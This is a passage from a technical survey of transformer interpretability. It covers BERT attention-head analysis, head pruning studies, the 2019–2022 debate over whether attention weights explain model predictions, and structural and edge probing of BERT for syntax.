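They then searched for heads that link a word to the participants in the situation it describes, such as "agitated" and "he" in "He was becoming agitated". Using 473 short sentences in which the linked words were at least two tokens apart, they found two heads whose average weight on such links, about 0.20 and 0.21, exceeded the 99th percentile for all heads. However, in any set of 144 different numbers, the top one or two will exceed the 99th percentile. Kovaleva and colleagues call the evidence limited. When they looked for heads linking verbs to subjects, the candidates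 were the ones with diagonal maps. Since English subjects usually stand next to their verbs, they could not tell whether these heads were tracking subjects or just adjacent words.

### Why so much weight goes to the separator token

BERT's input contains a few special tokens that don't represent words. One marks the start of the text, and another, the separator, marks the end of each passage. These tokens produced almost all of the vertical stripes. Clark and colleagues found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to separators. If heads spread their attention evenly, two separators among 128 tokens would together receive 1/64 of it.

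Clark and colleagues suspected that the separator works as a "no-op", a place for a head to put its attention weight when the head's function does not apply. In the head that links direct objects to verbs, for example, words other than nouns put most of their weight on the separator. If the separator collected a summary of its passage for other heads to use, heads should draw on the whole passage when they update it, but more than 90% of the weight at that point goes to the two separators themselves.

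They tested this idea by computing how strongly BERT's error at filling in hidden words responds to a small change in each attention weight. Because a head's output $o_i$ is a weighted sum of value vectors, the gradient of the error $\mathcal{L}$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o_i} \cdot v_j.$$

The first factor is the same for every token $j$ that the head could attend to, and only the value vector $v_j$ differs. From layer 5 onwards, where heads attend heavily to separators, the gradients for that attention were very small. So the separator's value vector adds little that the error is sensitive to, either because the vector is short (a point that came up again in the dispute over attention as explanation) or because it points in a direction that hardly affects the error.

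This is good evidence that a large attention weight can have almost no effect, but it doesn't show what would happen without the separator. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in one weight while the others stay fixed, but a head's weights must add up to 1. Without the separator, more than half of the weight in these layers would have to move to ordinary words, which might change the output a great deal. Pande and colleagues found that attention to separators falls in the last four layers after fine-tuning and took this as support for the no-op reading. The finding is also consistent with other accounts in which fine-tuning gives those layers a larger role. Generative models similarly put weight on the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink.

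### Removing heads from a trained model

None of these results show whether BERT needs the heads in question. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) ablated heads in two trained models: a BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another, and an English-to-French translator with 16 heads per layer. They set the output of one head at a time to zero, left everything else unchanged, and measured the score again.

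Most heads made little difference when removed individually. Only 8 of the 96 heads with which the translator processes the source sentence significantly changed its BLEU score of 36.05, and removing 4 of those 8 raised the score. (At the 1% significance threshold, about one head in 96 would pass by chance.) Removing all but one head from any single layer of BERT did not significantly reduce its accuracy, and the largest loss was under one percentage point. But doing the same to the translator's last layer of attention from the output to the source sentence lowered its BLEU score by 13.6 points.

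A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer objected that Michel and colleagues had used the test set to choose which head to keep, and had cut only one layer at a time to a single head. The team repeated the experiment with heads chosen on separate data, and cutting a BERT layer to one head again caused no significant loss in performance. But because they cut only one layer at a time, heads in the other layers may have compensated, as backup heads do.

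To remove heads across the whole model, Michel and colleagues ranked them by

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\,\text{Att}_h(x)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\, \text{Att}_h(x)}\right|,$$

where $\text{Att}_h(x)$ is the output of head $h$ on text $x$. This estimates from the gradient how much the error would change if the head's output shrank to zero. They could remove about 20% of the translator's heads and 40% of BERT's without a noticeable loss, after which performance fell sharply. Most heads are therefore dispensable one at a time, and most are still necessary as a group.

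Kovaleva and colleagues used a gentler ablation, giving all tokens equal weight in a head so that it still moved information but no longer selected any. On every task, disabling certain heads improved the score, by between 0.1 and 1.2 points for the best one. Testing 144 heads on the same data will produce some gains by chance, but on two tasks disabling a head improved the score even on average. Disabling either of the two heads that had seemed to link words with participants did not reduce accuracy on any task. This could mean that the pattern was present but unused, that other heads could supply the same information, or that the tasks did not require it.

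### Pruning while the model adapts

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) were more hopeful about interpretable heads. They studied translation models, not BERT, and first sorted the 48 heads that process the English source sentence. A head counted as positional if its largest weight fell on the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time, and as syntactic if it identified a relation at least 10% more accurately than the best fixed offset. One head in the first layer put its largest weight on rare words. In the model trained on film subtitles, it picked out the rarest word in 66% of the relevant sentences.

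Then they multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_i$ between 0 and 1 and continued training with a penalty for every open gate:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_i \big(1 - P(g_i = 0)\big).$$

Each gate was random during training, because a plain count of open gates has no usable gradient. By the end, nearly every gate was fully open or fully shut, and a larger $\lambda$ shut more of them. Training updated only the gates and the encoder, the half of the model that processes the source sentence, which kept the decoder from taking over the heads' functions.

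On English-to-Russian translation, 10 of the 48 heads were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model on news, and 4 were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU on subtitles. With 17 heads left, the model still had heads for every role that Voita and colleagues had identified, and the positional and syntactic heads were removed last. Voita and colleagues concluded that the heads with recognisable roles are the important ones. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, incorrectly report that this study ranked positional heads among the least important, when it found them to be among the most important.

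So disabling BERT's apparent specialists did no harm, while the specialist heads in the translation models were the last to be pruned. The models and tasks differ, and the studies also define importance differently. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) points out that Michel's and Kovaleva's groups held the other heads fixed, while Voita's let them adjust. Voita's experiment therefore shows which roles remain when a model has few heads. It does not necessarily show which heads the original model depended on, because after enough further training the surviving heads may no longer correspond to the old ones. Voita and colleagues saw this happen as they removed heads. Some roles "drifted" to other heads, and positional heads began to follow grammatical relations too.

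Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, tested whether the heads that survive pruning in BERT are the interpretable ones. They fine-tuned BERT five times on each of nine tasks, with different random starting values for the final classifier, and removed heads and MLPs as long as the model kept 90% of its performance. If certain heads held the linguistic knowledge a task needs, the same heads should survive each time. Agreement between the five runs was low, at 0.15 to 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Whether a head survived all five runs was almost unrelated to whether it had a heterogeneous attention map, with a correlation of 0.015. About 22% of the heads survived when they removed only heads, compared with 49% when they also removed MLPs.

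A head's importance thus depends on the task and the rest of the model, and removing the head cannot by itself establish its function. Setting a head's output to zero deletes both its choice of tokens and the information it takes from them. If translation gets worse without a head that links objects to verbs, the head contributed something useful, but the link may have been incidental. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tests the choice of tokens separately in small generative models by changing only a head's query and key matrices. One version sets both matrices to zero, so the head spreads its weight evenly while its value and output matrices stay intact, much as in Kovaleva's ablation. Another returns them to their values at the first step of training. If performance drops under either change, the head's choice of tokens mattered. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) adds a control by ablating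 an equal number of randomly chosen heads, since removing any large set of heads is likely to do some damage.

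## The dispute over attention as explanation, 2019 to 2022

The pruning studies measured how much removing a head reduced a model's average performance on a test set, but many people who presented attention maps wanted to explain a single decision. They would show a film review with the words that received the most attention shaded, and readers took those words to be the reason for the classifier's decision.

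An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it identifies what the model's output depended on. If a classifier labels a review negative because of its length, an attention map that highlights the word "waste" is plausible but unfaithful. From 2019, researchers argued over whether attention maps are faithful and whether they need to be.

### Correlations and swapped weights

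Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction. Their main models were classifiers with one attention layer. A bidirectional LSTM computes a hidden state $h_t$ for every word, attention gives each state a weight $\alpha_t$, and a final layer turns the weighted sum into an output:

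$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. For comparison, they trained models with a much simpler encoder, in which $h_t$ depends on word $t$ alone.

They measured each word's importance in two ways. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's input vector while the attention weights stay fixed. Leave-one-out measures how far the output moves when the word is deleted. They compared each resulting ranking of the words with the attention ranking using Kendall's τ. This is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a τ of 0.4 means agreement on 70% of pairs, and unrelated rankings score about 0. The table gives averages over the test texts, with a range where the classes or subtasks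 differed.

| Data set | LSTM, attention and gradient | LSTM, attention and leave-one-out | Simple encoder, attention and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Drug reactions in tweets | 0.45 | 0.29–0.40 | 0.71 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
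| World or business news (AG News) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Diabetes, from hospital summaries | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Acute or chronic anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Questions on toy stories (bAbI) | 0.17–0.30 | 0.11–0.31 | 0.66–0.84 |
| Does one sentence imply another? (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

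With an LSTM, the agreement is weak everywhere and close to zero for hockey and baseball. It is much stronger with the simple encoder. Jain and Wallace suspected that the LSTM caused the weak agreement, because its hidden state at a word can reflect every word in the text. A heat map shows the weight on that hidden state as if it belonged to the one word.

Jain and Wallace acknowledged a weakness of Kendall's τ. A long text contains many irrelevant words, and their order in any ranking is mostly noise. But this noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was still considerably higher than the agreement between attention and leave-one-out on every data set except SNLI. Neither gradients nor leave-one-out is a ground truth, and Jain and Wallace did not treat them as one.

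They then changed the attention weights and left the hidden states alone. In one experiment, they shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. This change was tiny for many texts, even when a single word had originally held most of the weight. In the other experiment, an optimiser searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of the original output (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference in weights by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and at most 0.69.

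One negative film review contains the phrase "what a waste of time". The model put its largest attention weight on "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. The optimiser found attention weights that favoured "was" and produced the same probability. Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

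Diabetes was an exception. For patients who had the disease, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and alternative weights were hard to find by optimisation, probably because a few words determine the prediction in these cases. This shows that the tests can support attention as an explanation.

### Removing items until the decision flips

An attention weight multiplies a hidden state, so comparing the weight with the importance of a word may be an unfair test. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding test, checking only whether the weight reflects the importance of the vector it multiplies. They set selected weights to zero in trained classifiers, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran the final layer again. The classifiers sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics and predicted the ratings of reviews from three sources.

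Some of the classifiers attend first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. For one of these, removing the most heavily weighted sentence of a Yahoo question changed the predicted topic in 9.2% of cases, against 1.8% for a randomly chosen sentence. The weights therefore carry some information about importance. But in 89.6% of cases neither removal changed the prediction, even though a question has only about six sentences. Any one of several sentences may be enough to identify the topic.

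Serrano and Smith next removed items in ranked order, from the top, until the model's decision flipped. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking by gradient, which measures how strongly the predicted class's probability responds to each attention weight. In each of the 16 models whose encoder mixes information between words, the gradient ranking flipped the decision with fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. In models with a recurrent encoder and a single attention layer over hundreds of words, the decision often didn't change until a large fraction of the words had been removed.

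This comparison somewhat favours the gradient, which gives its highest ranks to items that support the predicted class. Attention may also give weight to items that count against that class, such as a compliment in a hostile review, and removing the compliment can only strengthen the negative prediction. Serrano and Smith accept that their definition of importance is strict in this respect.

They also varied the encoder. Decisions flipped sooner when each vector covered only a word and its two neighbours on either side, and sooner still when it covered the word alone. In the word-only models, attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. This matches what Jain and Wallace found with their simple encoder. Attention tracks importance fairly well when each vector describes its own word, but stops doing so once a recurrent network has mixed information across words.

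### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the swapped weights. The component that computes attention weights is trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights separately for each text, so their alternatives did not come from a trained model, and perhaps no single model could produce them all.

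They also objected that finding a second explanation does not refute the first. In their words, attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation". A yes-or-no classifier makes alternatives especially easy to find. If we write $s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$ for the score of word $t$, the output becomes

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\Big),$$

which depends on the weights only through one weighted average. An IMDB review has 179 words on average. New weights leave its output unchanged if they sum to 1 and give the same average score, which leaves 177 directions in which they can move. If the LSTM has spread the verdict so evenly that all the scores are nearly equal, the weights hardly matter at all.

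They proposed four tests of their own, all on yes-or-no tasks:

1. **Equal weights.** Train the model with the same fixed weight on every word. If it does as well as before, it never needed attention and the weights have nothing to explain.
2. **Random seeds.** Retrain the ordinary model from different random starting values and see how much its attention varies anyway.
3. **A simpler network.** Replace the LSTM with a small network that processes each word separately, and combine its outputs using weights fixed in advance. If the LSTM's weights help this network, they must say something about which words matter.
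4. **A trained adversary.** Train a complete second model to copy the first one's predictions while its attention differs as much as possible.

For the fourth test, the second model $a$ minimises the following loss relative to the original model $b$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

TVD measures the distance between the two predictions, KL measures how far apart the two sets of attention weights are, and a larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on making the weights differ.

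Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news data sets because setting all attention weights equal lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01 on each. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. One of the two, the hockey-or-baseball task, had given Jain and Wallace their lowest correlations, so their most striking results came from a model that barely needed attention. The F1 scores for the other four data sets are below, with $\lambda = 0.001$ for the adversary.

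| Model and source of its weights | Diabetes | Anemia | IMDB | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, ordinary attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.902 | 0.831 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.879 | 0.822 |
| LSTM, trained adversary | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.905 | 0.815 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Simple network, weights it learns itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
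| Simple network, the LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Simple network, the adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

The attention of these adversarial models diverged widely from the original's, by 0.58 to 0.65 on average, yet they classified as well as the original on the IMDB and anemia data sets. Milder adversarial models, with divergences between 0.41 and 0.51, came within 0.01 of the original F1 on all four data sets. So training can produce a working model with quite different attention, as Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged. They also showed that the per-text search had made the weights seem much easier to change than they are.

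"Attention is not not Explanation" (2019) based its main evidence for attention on a simple network that processed each word separately and combined the results using attention weights. The network did better with weights from a trained LSTM than with weights it learned itself. On IMDB and SST, it did far worse with weights from an adversary, a model trained to match the LSTM's predictions with different attention weights, than with equal weights. The paper concluded that ordinary attention captures something real about how the words relate to the label.

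In the random-seed test, attention across eight retrained models stayed much the same on SST but varied widely on texts of patients without diabetes. Wiegreffe and Pinter took the variation as a reason to be less impressed by the divergent weights that Jain and Wallace had found for those texts. It is also a reason not to read an attention map as a fact about the disease, since an equally good model might produce a different map.

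### What the two sides established

The objection that nobody trained a model with the swapped weights does not invalidate the shuffling result. Every intervention overrides values, and this one showed that for many texts the output hardly depended on which word held the large weight. The optimiser's results are weaker evidence because it looked specifically for changes that cancel out, and finding one is little evidence of what other changes would do.

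The simple network shows that the LSTM's weights fall on informative words, which makes the attention maps plausible but can't show that the LSTM relied on those words. The IMDB adversary, for example, scored 0.905 although its weights were a poor guide to the informative words, so its hidden states must have carried the sentiment to whichever positions received the weight. It is a properly trained model with a misleading attention map, and someone who saw only its accuracy would have no reason to distrust the map. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) cites related work by Danish Pruthi's group, who manipulated models into producing different attention with very little loss of accuracy.

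Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that whether attention counts as explanation depends on which kind of explanation a person wants. One decision can have several plausible explanations. For someone who wants the one faithful explanation, they thought the requirement that different attention weights should change the prediction was well defined, and that their own adversarial models were a reason for caution.

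All of these experiments used classifiers with at most two layers of attention, and none used a transformer. Transformers raise further difficulties, some of which arise even within a single attention head.

### A weight is only half of a contribution

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, start from the formula for a head's output. Because the operations are linear, we can apply the value and output matrices to each token's activation $x_j$ before summing. If $f(x_j)$ is the resulting vector, the head adds

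$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

to the residual stream of token $i$. The contribution of token $j$ is the whole product $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, and its size is the weight times the length of the vector.

Suppose a head gives token A a weight of 0.9 and token B a weight of 0.1, and their transformed vectors are (0.1, 0) and (0, 3). Token A contributes (0.09, 0) to the head's output, with length 0.09, and token B contributes (0, 0.3), with length 0.3. An attention map would shade A nine times as heavily as B, although B contributes more than three times as much.

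Vector lengths do differ in BERT, ranging from 0.96 to 12.66 in the head where they varied most. For the separator token, weight and length largely offset each other, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (on a scale from −1 to 1). The same tendency was weaker for punctuation and for the token that marks the start of the text, and for all other tokens the correlation was only −0.06. The separator therefore contributes little despite its large weights, which supports Clark and colleagues' view that attention to it is a no-op. Rarer words also tended to have longer vectors, with a correlation of 0.75, while the weights showed almost no relation to word frequency.

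Kobayashi and colleagues then returned to word alignment, using a German-to-English transformer. For each English word, they took the source word with the largest attention weight, or with the largest weighted vector, and compared the result with human alignments. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with weighted vectors, compared with 28.4% for fast-align, which Koehn and Knowles had used as their reference. These rates come from matching each source word to the English word the decoder had just received. Matching it to the word the decoder was about to produce, which is the usual way to read attention, gave much higher error rates of 47.7% with weights and 41.4% with weighted vectors.

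The length of a token's contribution is a better measure than its attention weight, but it ignores direction. Contributions of (3, 0) and (−3, 0) each have length 3 but sum to zero. A long contribution may also have no effect on the output if no later layer uses it.

### Why many weight tables give the same output

Brunner and colleagues proved that on long texts a head's output does not determine its weights. Take a text of 128 tokens and a head of BERT, whose value vectors have 64 numbers each. Let $a$ be the row of 128 weights for one token and $V$ the table of value vectors, with 128 rows and 64 columns. The head computes $aV$. Changing the weights by $u$ gives

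$$(a + u)V = aV + uV,$$

so the output stays exactly the same whenever $uV = 0$. This is a system of 64 equations, one for each column of $V$, in 128 unknowns. Its solutions form a space of at least 128 − 64 = 64 dimensions. The weights must still sum to 1, so the entries of $u$ must sum to 0. That is one more equation, and it leaves at least 63 dimensions. For $d_s$ tokens and $d_v$ value dimensions, the general figure is at least $d_s - d_v - 1$.

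The new weights must also be nonnegative. A softmax never produces an exact zero, so a small enough step always satisfies this. Along a direction $u$, the largest allowed step is the smallest value of $a_j / |u_j|$ among the entries where $u_j$ is negative. There are therefore infinitely many alternative sets of weights, but they may all be close to the original.

An attention head with three tokens whose values are the numbers 1, 2 and 3 shows both situations. A change to its attention weights preserves both their sum and the output only if it is a multiple of (1, −2, 1).

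| Original weights | Output | Most distant alternatives with the same output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 2 | (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) |
| (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | 2 | (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 1.03 | (0.985, 0, 0.015) and (0.97, 0.03, 0) |

In the second row, nearly all the weight is on the middle token, but all of it could be moved to the other two tokens without changing the output, because the middle token's value is the average of theirs. In the last row, the other tokens' values cannot reproduce the value of the heavily weighted token, so its weight is almost fixed. We therefore need the value vectors to tell whether a map with one dominant token is close to unique or not unique at all.

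The proof describes what a head would output under other weights, but it does not show that the head could produce those weights, which must come from queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, a 2021 follow-up, points out that the size of the key vectors therefore matters too. If each key has 64 numbers, a 128-by-128 table of scores has a rank of at most 64, which rules out most conceivable tables.

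Brunner and colleagues proposed keeping only the part of the attention weights $a$ that affects the output, by removing the component that lies in the space of solutions to $uV = 0$. They call the rest effective attention. It normally equals ordinary attention on texts of up to 64 tokens, but the two increasingly differ on longer texts. In BERT's middle layers, effective attention no longer peaked on the separator, which agrees with the results from gradients and vector lengths. However, effective weights can be negative, which makes them hard to interpret as shares.

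In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) changed the method so that the weights still sum to 1, and offered a proof that they are never negative. The proof is mistaken, since their method turns the weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) in the last row of the table into about (0.82, 0.33, −0.15).

### Mixing across layers and attention rollout

Transformers also mix information between tokens at every layer. Brunner and colleagues used the gradient of each BERT activation with respect to each input to estimate how much of the activation comes from the input token at the same position. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token was the largest contributor for 30% of positions. A learned linear map could still identify the original token in 93% of cases at the last layer, so an activation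 keeps its token's identity even when most of its content comes from other tokens. A large attention weight on "cat" in layer 10 is therefore a weight on a mixture of information from "cat" and other tokens.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace attention back to the input words. Their method, attention rollout, averages the attention patterns of all heads in a layer into one table $W$. To allow for the residual stream, they mix this table in equal parts with the identity matrix $I$, and then multiply the results through the layers:

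$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

Each entry of $R$ is found by multiplying the weights along each path from an input token to a final position, then summing these products over all such paths.

Suppose a model has two layers, each with one head, and both heads have the pattern for "The cat slept" from the start of the report. After the averaging step, the row for "slept" is (0.045, 0.333, 0.623) and the row for "cat" is (0.189, 0.811, 0). Multiplying the two layers' matrices gives "slept" shares of 0.136 for "The", 0.477 for "cat" and 0.388 for itself. Nearly half of the share for "The" comes through "cat", which attends to "The" in the first layer before "slept" attends to "cat" in the second.

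They also proposed attention flow, which treats attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from each input token to the final position. To test both methods, they trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with an "unknown" marker, measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and correlated these changes with the attention scores for the token the model predicts from. The table gives average rank correlations over 2,000 sentences.

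| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Raw attention loses its connection with the input words after the first layer, as expected from mixing, and rollout restores it. But raw attention in the first layer, before any mixing, already scores 0.69, so rolling out all six layers gained almost nothing over using the first alone. On a small version of BERT fine-tuned for sentiment, none of the methods did well. Correlations with input gradients at the last layer were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

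Rollout leaves out the value vectors, so it would still shade token A in the example of the two vectors. It also leaves out the MLPs and always gives attention and the old vector equal weight. Abnar and Zuidema warn about these simplifications and add that the mask in a generative model will tilt the scores towards the start of the text.

Researchers still use attention rollout. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies it to an image transformer and notes that the map it produces does not depend on the predicted class, so it cannot show why the model predicted one class rather than another. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) explicitly limits its claims to the propagation that rollout computes, not how the hidden states actually change.

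### Where the debate settled

*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the work that followed the two 2019 papers. Much of that work supported Jain and Wallace on classifiers that add attention to an LSTM. Mohankumar and colleagues repeated the shuffling on several tasks, with similar results. They also found that on some data sets much of the attention went to punctuation, which is not even plausible as an explanation. Tutek and Šnajder traced the problem to hidden states that all have roughly the same influence on the prediction. Several groups then changed how such models are trained, so that each hidden state stays closer to its own word.

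The answer also depended on the task. According to Vashishth and colleagues, attention over a single text, as in sentiment classification, works much like a gate that scales each hidden state, and its weights do not explain the decision. This argument does not apply to self-attention in transformers. Bibal and colleagues were more positive about syntax, where studies such as Clark's had found heads that follow particular relations. Those studies offer global explanations, which describe how a model behaves in general, while the dispute was mostly about local ones, which account for a single decision. For example, knowing that a head reliably links objects to their verbs does not explain why the model classified a particular review as negative.

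*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) still found no definitive theoretical support for either side, since both had relied mainly on experiments. Bibal and colleagues noted that few studies in the debate had analysed models with several heads per layer, the design that nearly all language models use, and called for work on how far the findings from single heads apply to such models.

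## Probing BERT for grammar, 2019 to 2022

Researchers had used attention maps to find heads that follow single grammatical relations, but no head that captures the structure of a whole sentence. From 2019, other researchers looked for that structure in BERT's activations and tried to find out at which layers different kinds of linguistic information become readable.

### A parse tree in the distances between words

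The dependencies in a sentence form a tree, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. The sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food" contains the string "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one who has run out. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post accompanying the original paper, notes that the tree reflects this by placing "was" one step from "chef" and four steps from "store". The distances between all pairs of words determine the tree, because the linked words are exactly the pairs at distance 1.

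Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether a linear transformation of the activations reproduces these distances. Their probe multiplies the difference between two words' activations by a learned matrix $B$ and takes the squared length of the result:

$$d_B(i,j) = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

Training adjusts only $B$. It minimises the average gap between $d_B$ and the true tree distance $d_T$ over sentences that linguists have parsed by hand. For a sentence of $n$ words, the loss is

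$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\big|\,d_T(i,j) - d_B(i,j)\,\big|.$$

To get a tree for a new sentence, the researcher computes all the predicted distances and finds the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects every word with the smallest total distance.

In "She ate the cake", the grammatical links are She–ate, ate–cake and cake–the. Suppose each activation has four numbers, the fourth is unrelated to grammar, and training has found a $B$ that drops it.

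| Word | Activation $h$ | $Bh$ |
|---|---|---|
| She | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| ate | (0, 0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 0) |
| the | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |
| cake | (0, 1, 0, 3) | (0, 1, 0) |

Before the transformation, "She" is closer to "the" (squared distance 3) than to "ate" (10). Afterwards, the squared distances match the tree exactly:

| | ate | the | cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | 1 | 3 | 2 |
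| ate | | 2 | 1 |
| the | | | 1 |

The tree starts with "She", which connects to the nearest word, "ate". Of the remaining words, "cake" is the closest to either of these, at distance 1 from "ate", so it connects to "ate". The last word, "the", connects to "cake", also at distance 1. Small errors need not change the tree. If the probe predicted a distance of 1.4 between "ate" and "cake" and got every other distance right, the loss would be 0.05 and the tree would be the same.

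Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than plain ones but left open why. The example suggests that squared distances can reproduce trees that plain distances cannot. Each link has its own direction at right angles to the others, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between the ends of a three-link path is 3. With plain distances, a verb with three dependents is already impossible to represent. Each dependent would have to be at distance 1 from the verb and 2 from the other two dependents, so every pair would have to lie on directly opposite sides of the verb, which three points cannot do.

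A second probe uses a matrix trained to make the squared length of each word's transformed vector equal the word's depth, the number of links between it and the root of the tree. In the example, the same $B$ happens to do this, with depths of 0 for "ate", 1 for "She" and "cake", and 2 for "the". Depth gives the direction of a link, since the deeper word depends on the other.

### Scores for ELMo and BERT

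Hewitt and Manning used sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* to apply both probes to BERT and to ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers of LSTMs that read text in both directions. The table shows the share of tree links that the distance probe placed correctly, ignoring direction, and the share of sentences in which the depth probe found the root.

| Source of the tree | Links correct | Root correct |
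|---|---|---|
| Link each word to the next | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors, before any context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| Averages of these vectors, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7% | 54.3% |
| The same vectors after an untrained LSTM layer | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |

Linking each word to the next gets nearly half the links right, so the baseline for this test is high. The fairest comparison for ELMo's first layer is the untrained layer, which has the same design and size. ELMo's layer scores 17 points higher because of training. On inspection, most of the untrained layer's trees were simple variations on the word-to-word chain.

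The probe also needed only a small part of BERT-large's 1,024-dimensional activation space, since giving $B$ more than 64 or 128 rows did not improve the results further. Later work found that the relevant directions can be common to many languages. According to *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022), a single linear probe recovered tree distances from multilingual BERT's activations in every language tested.

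The blog post also tests whether the probe places subjects near their verbs only because both are singular or both plural. When the experimenters gave BERT sentences with the wrong verb form, the predicted distances stayed largely the same, so matching number was probably not the whole explanation. But the post shows only a few sentences, and some of the recovered trees attach "the" to a verb, which is a basic parsing error.

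### Edge probing and the layer order

The structural probe recovers the links between words but not their labels, such as subject or object. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) used a method called edge probing, which gives a probe the activations for the relevant words and trains it to predict the label. For "Mary pushed John", the probe receives the activations for "pushed" and "Mary" and should label Mary as the one who pushes. The same format fits eight kinds of task, including parts of speech, types of phrase, dependency labels, types of named entity (person, organisation and so on), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference.

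The edge probe merges the activations in each span of words using learned weights and passes the result to a small network, so it is not linear. Its input covers only the marked words, so any information about the rest of the sentence must come from the language model. Comparing its results with those of a probe on word vectors without context shows how much that information helps. For dependency labels, ELMo's context raised the F1 score from 80 to 94 out of 100. For named entities, the score rose only from 92 to 96, because a name like "Disney" usually refers to a company whatever the sentence. Overall, context helped much more with syntax than with meaning.

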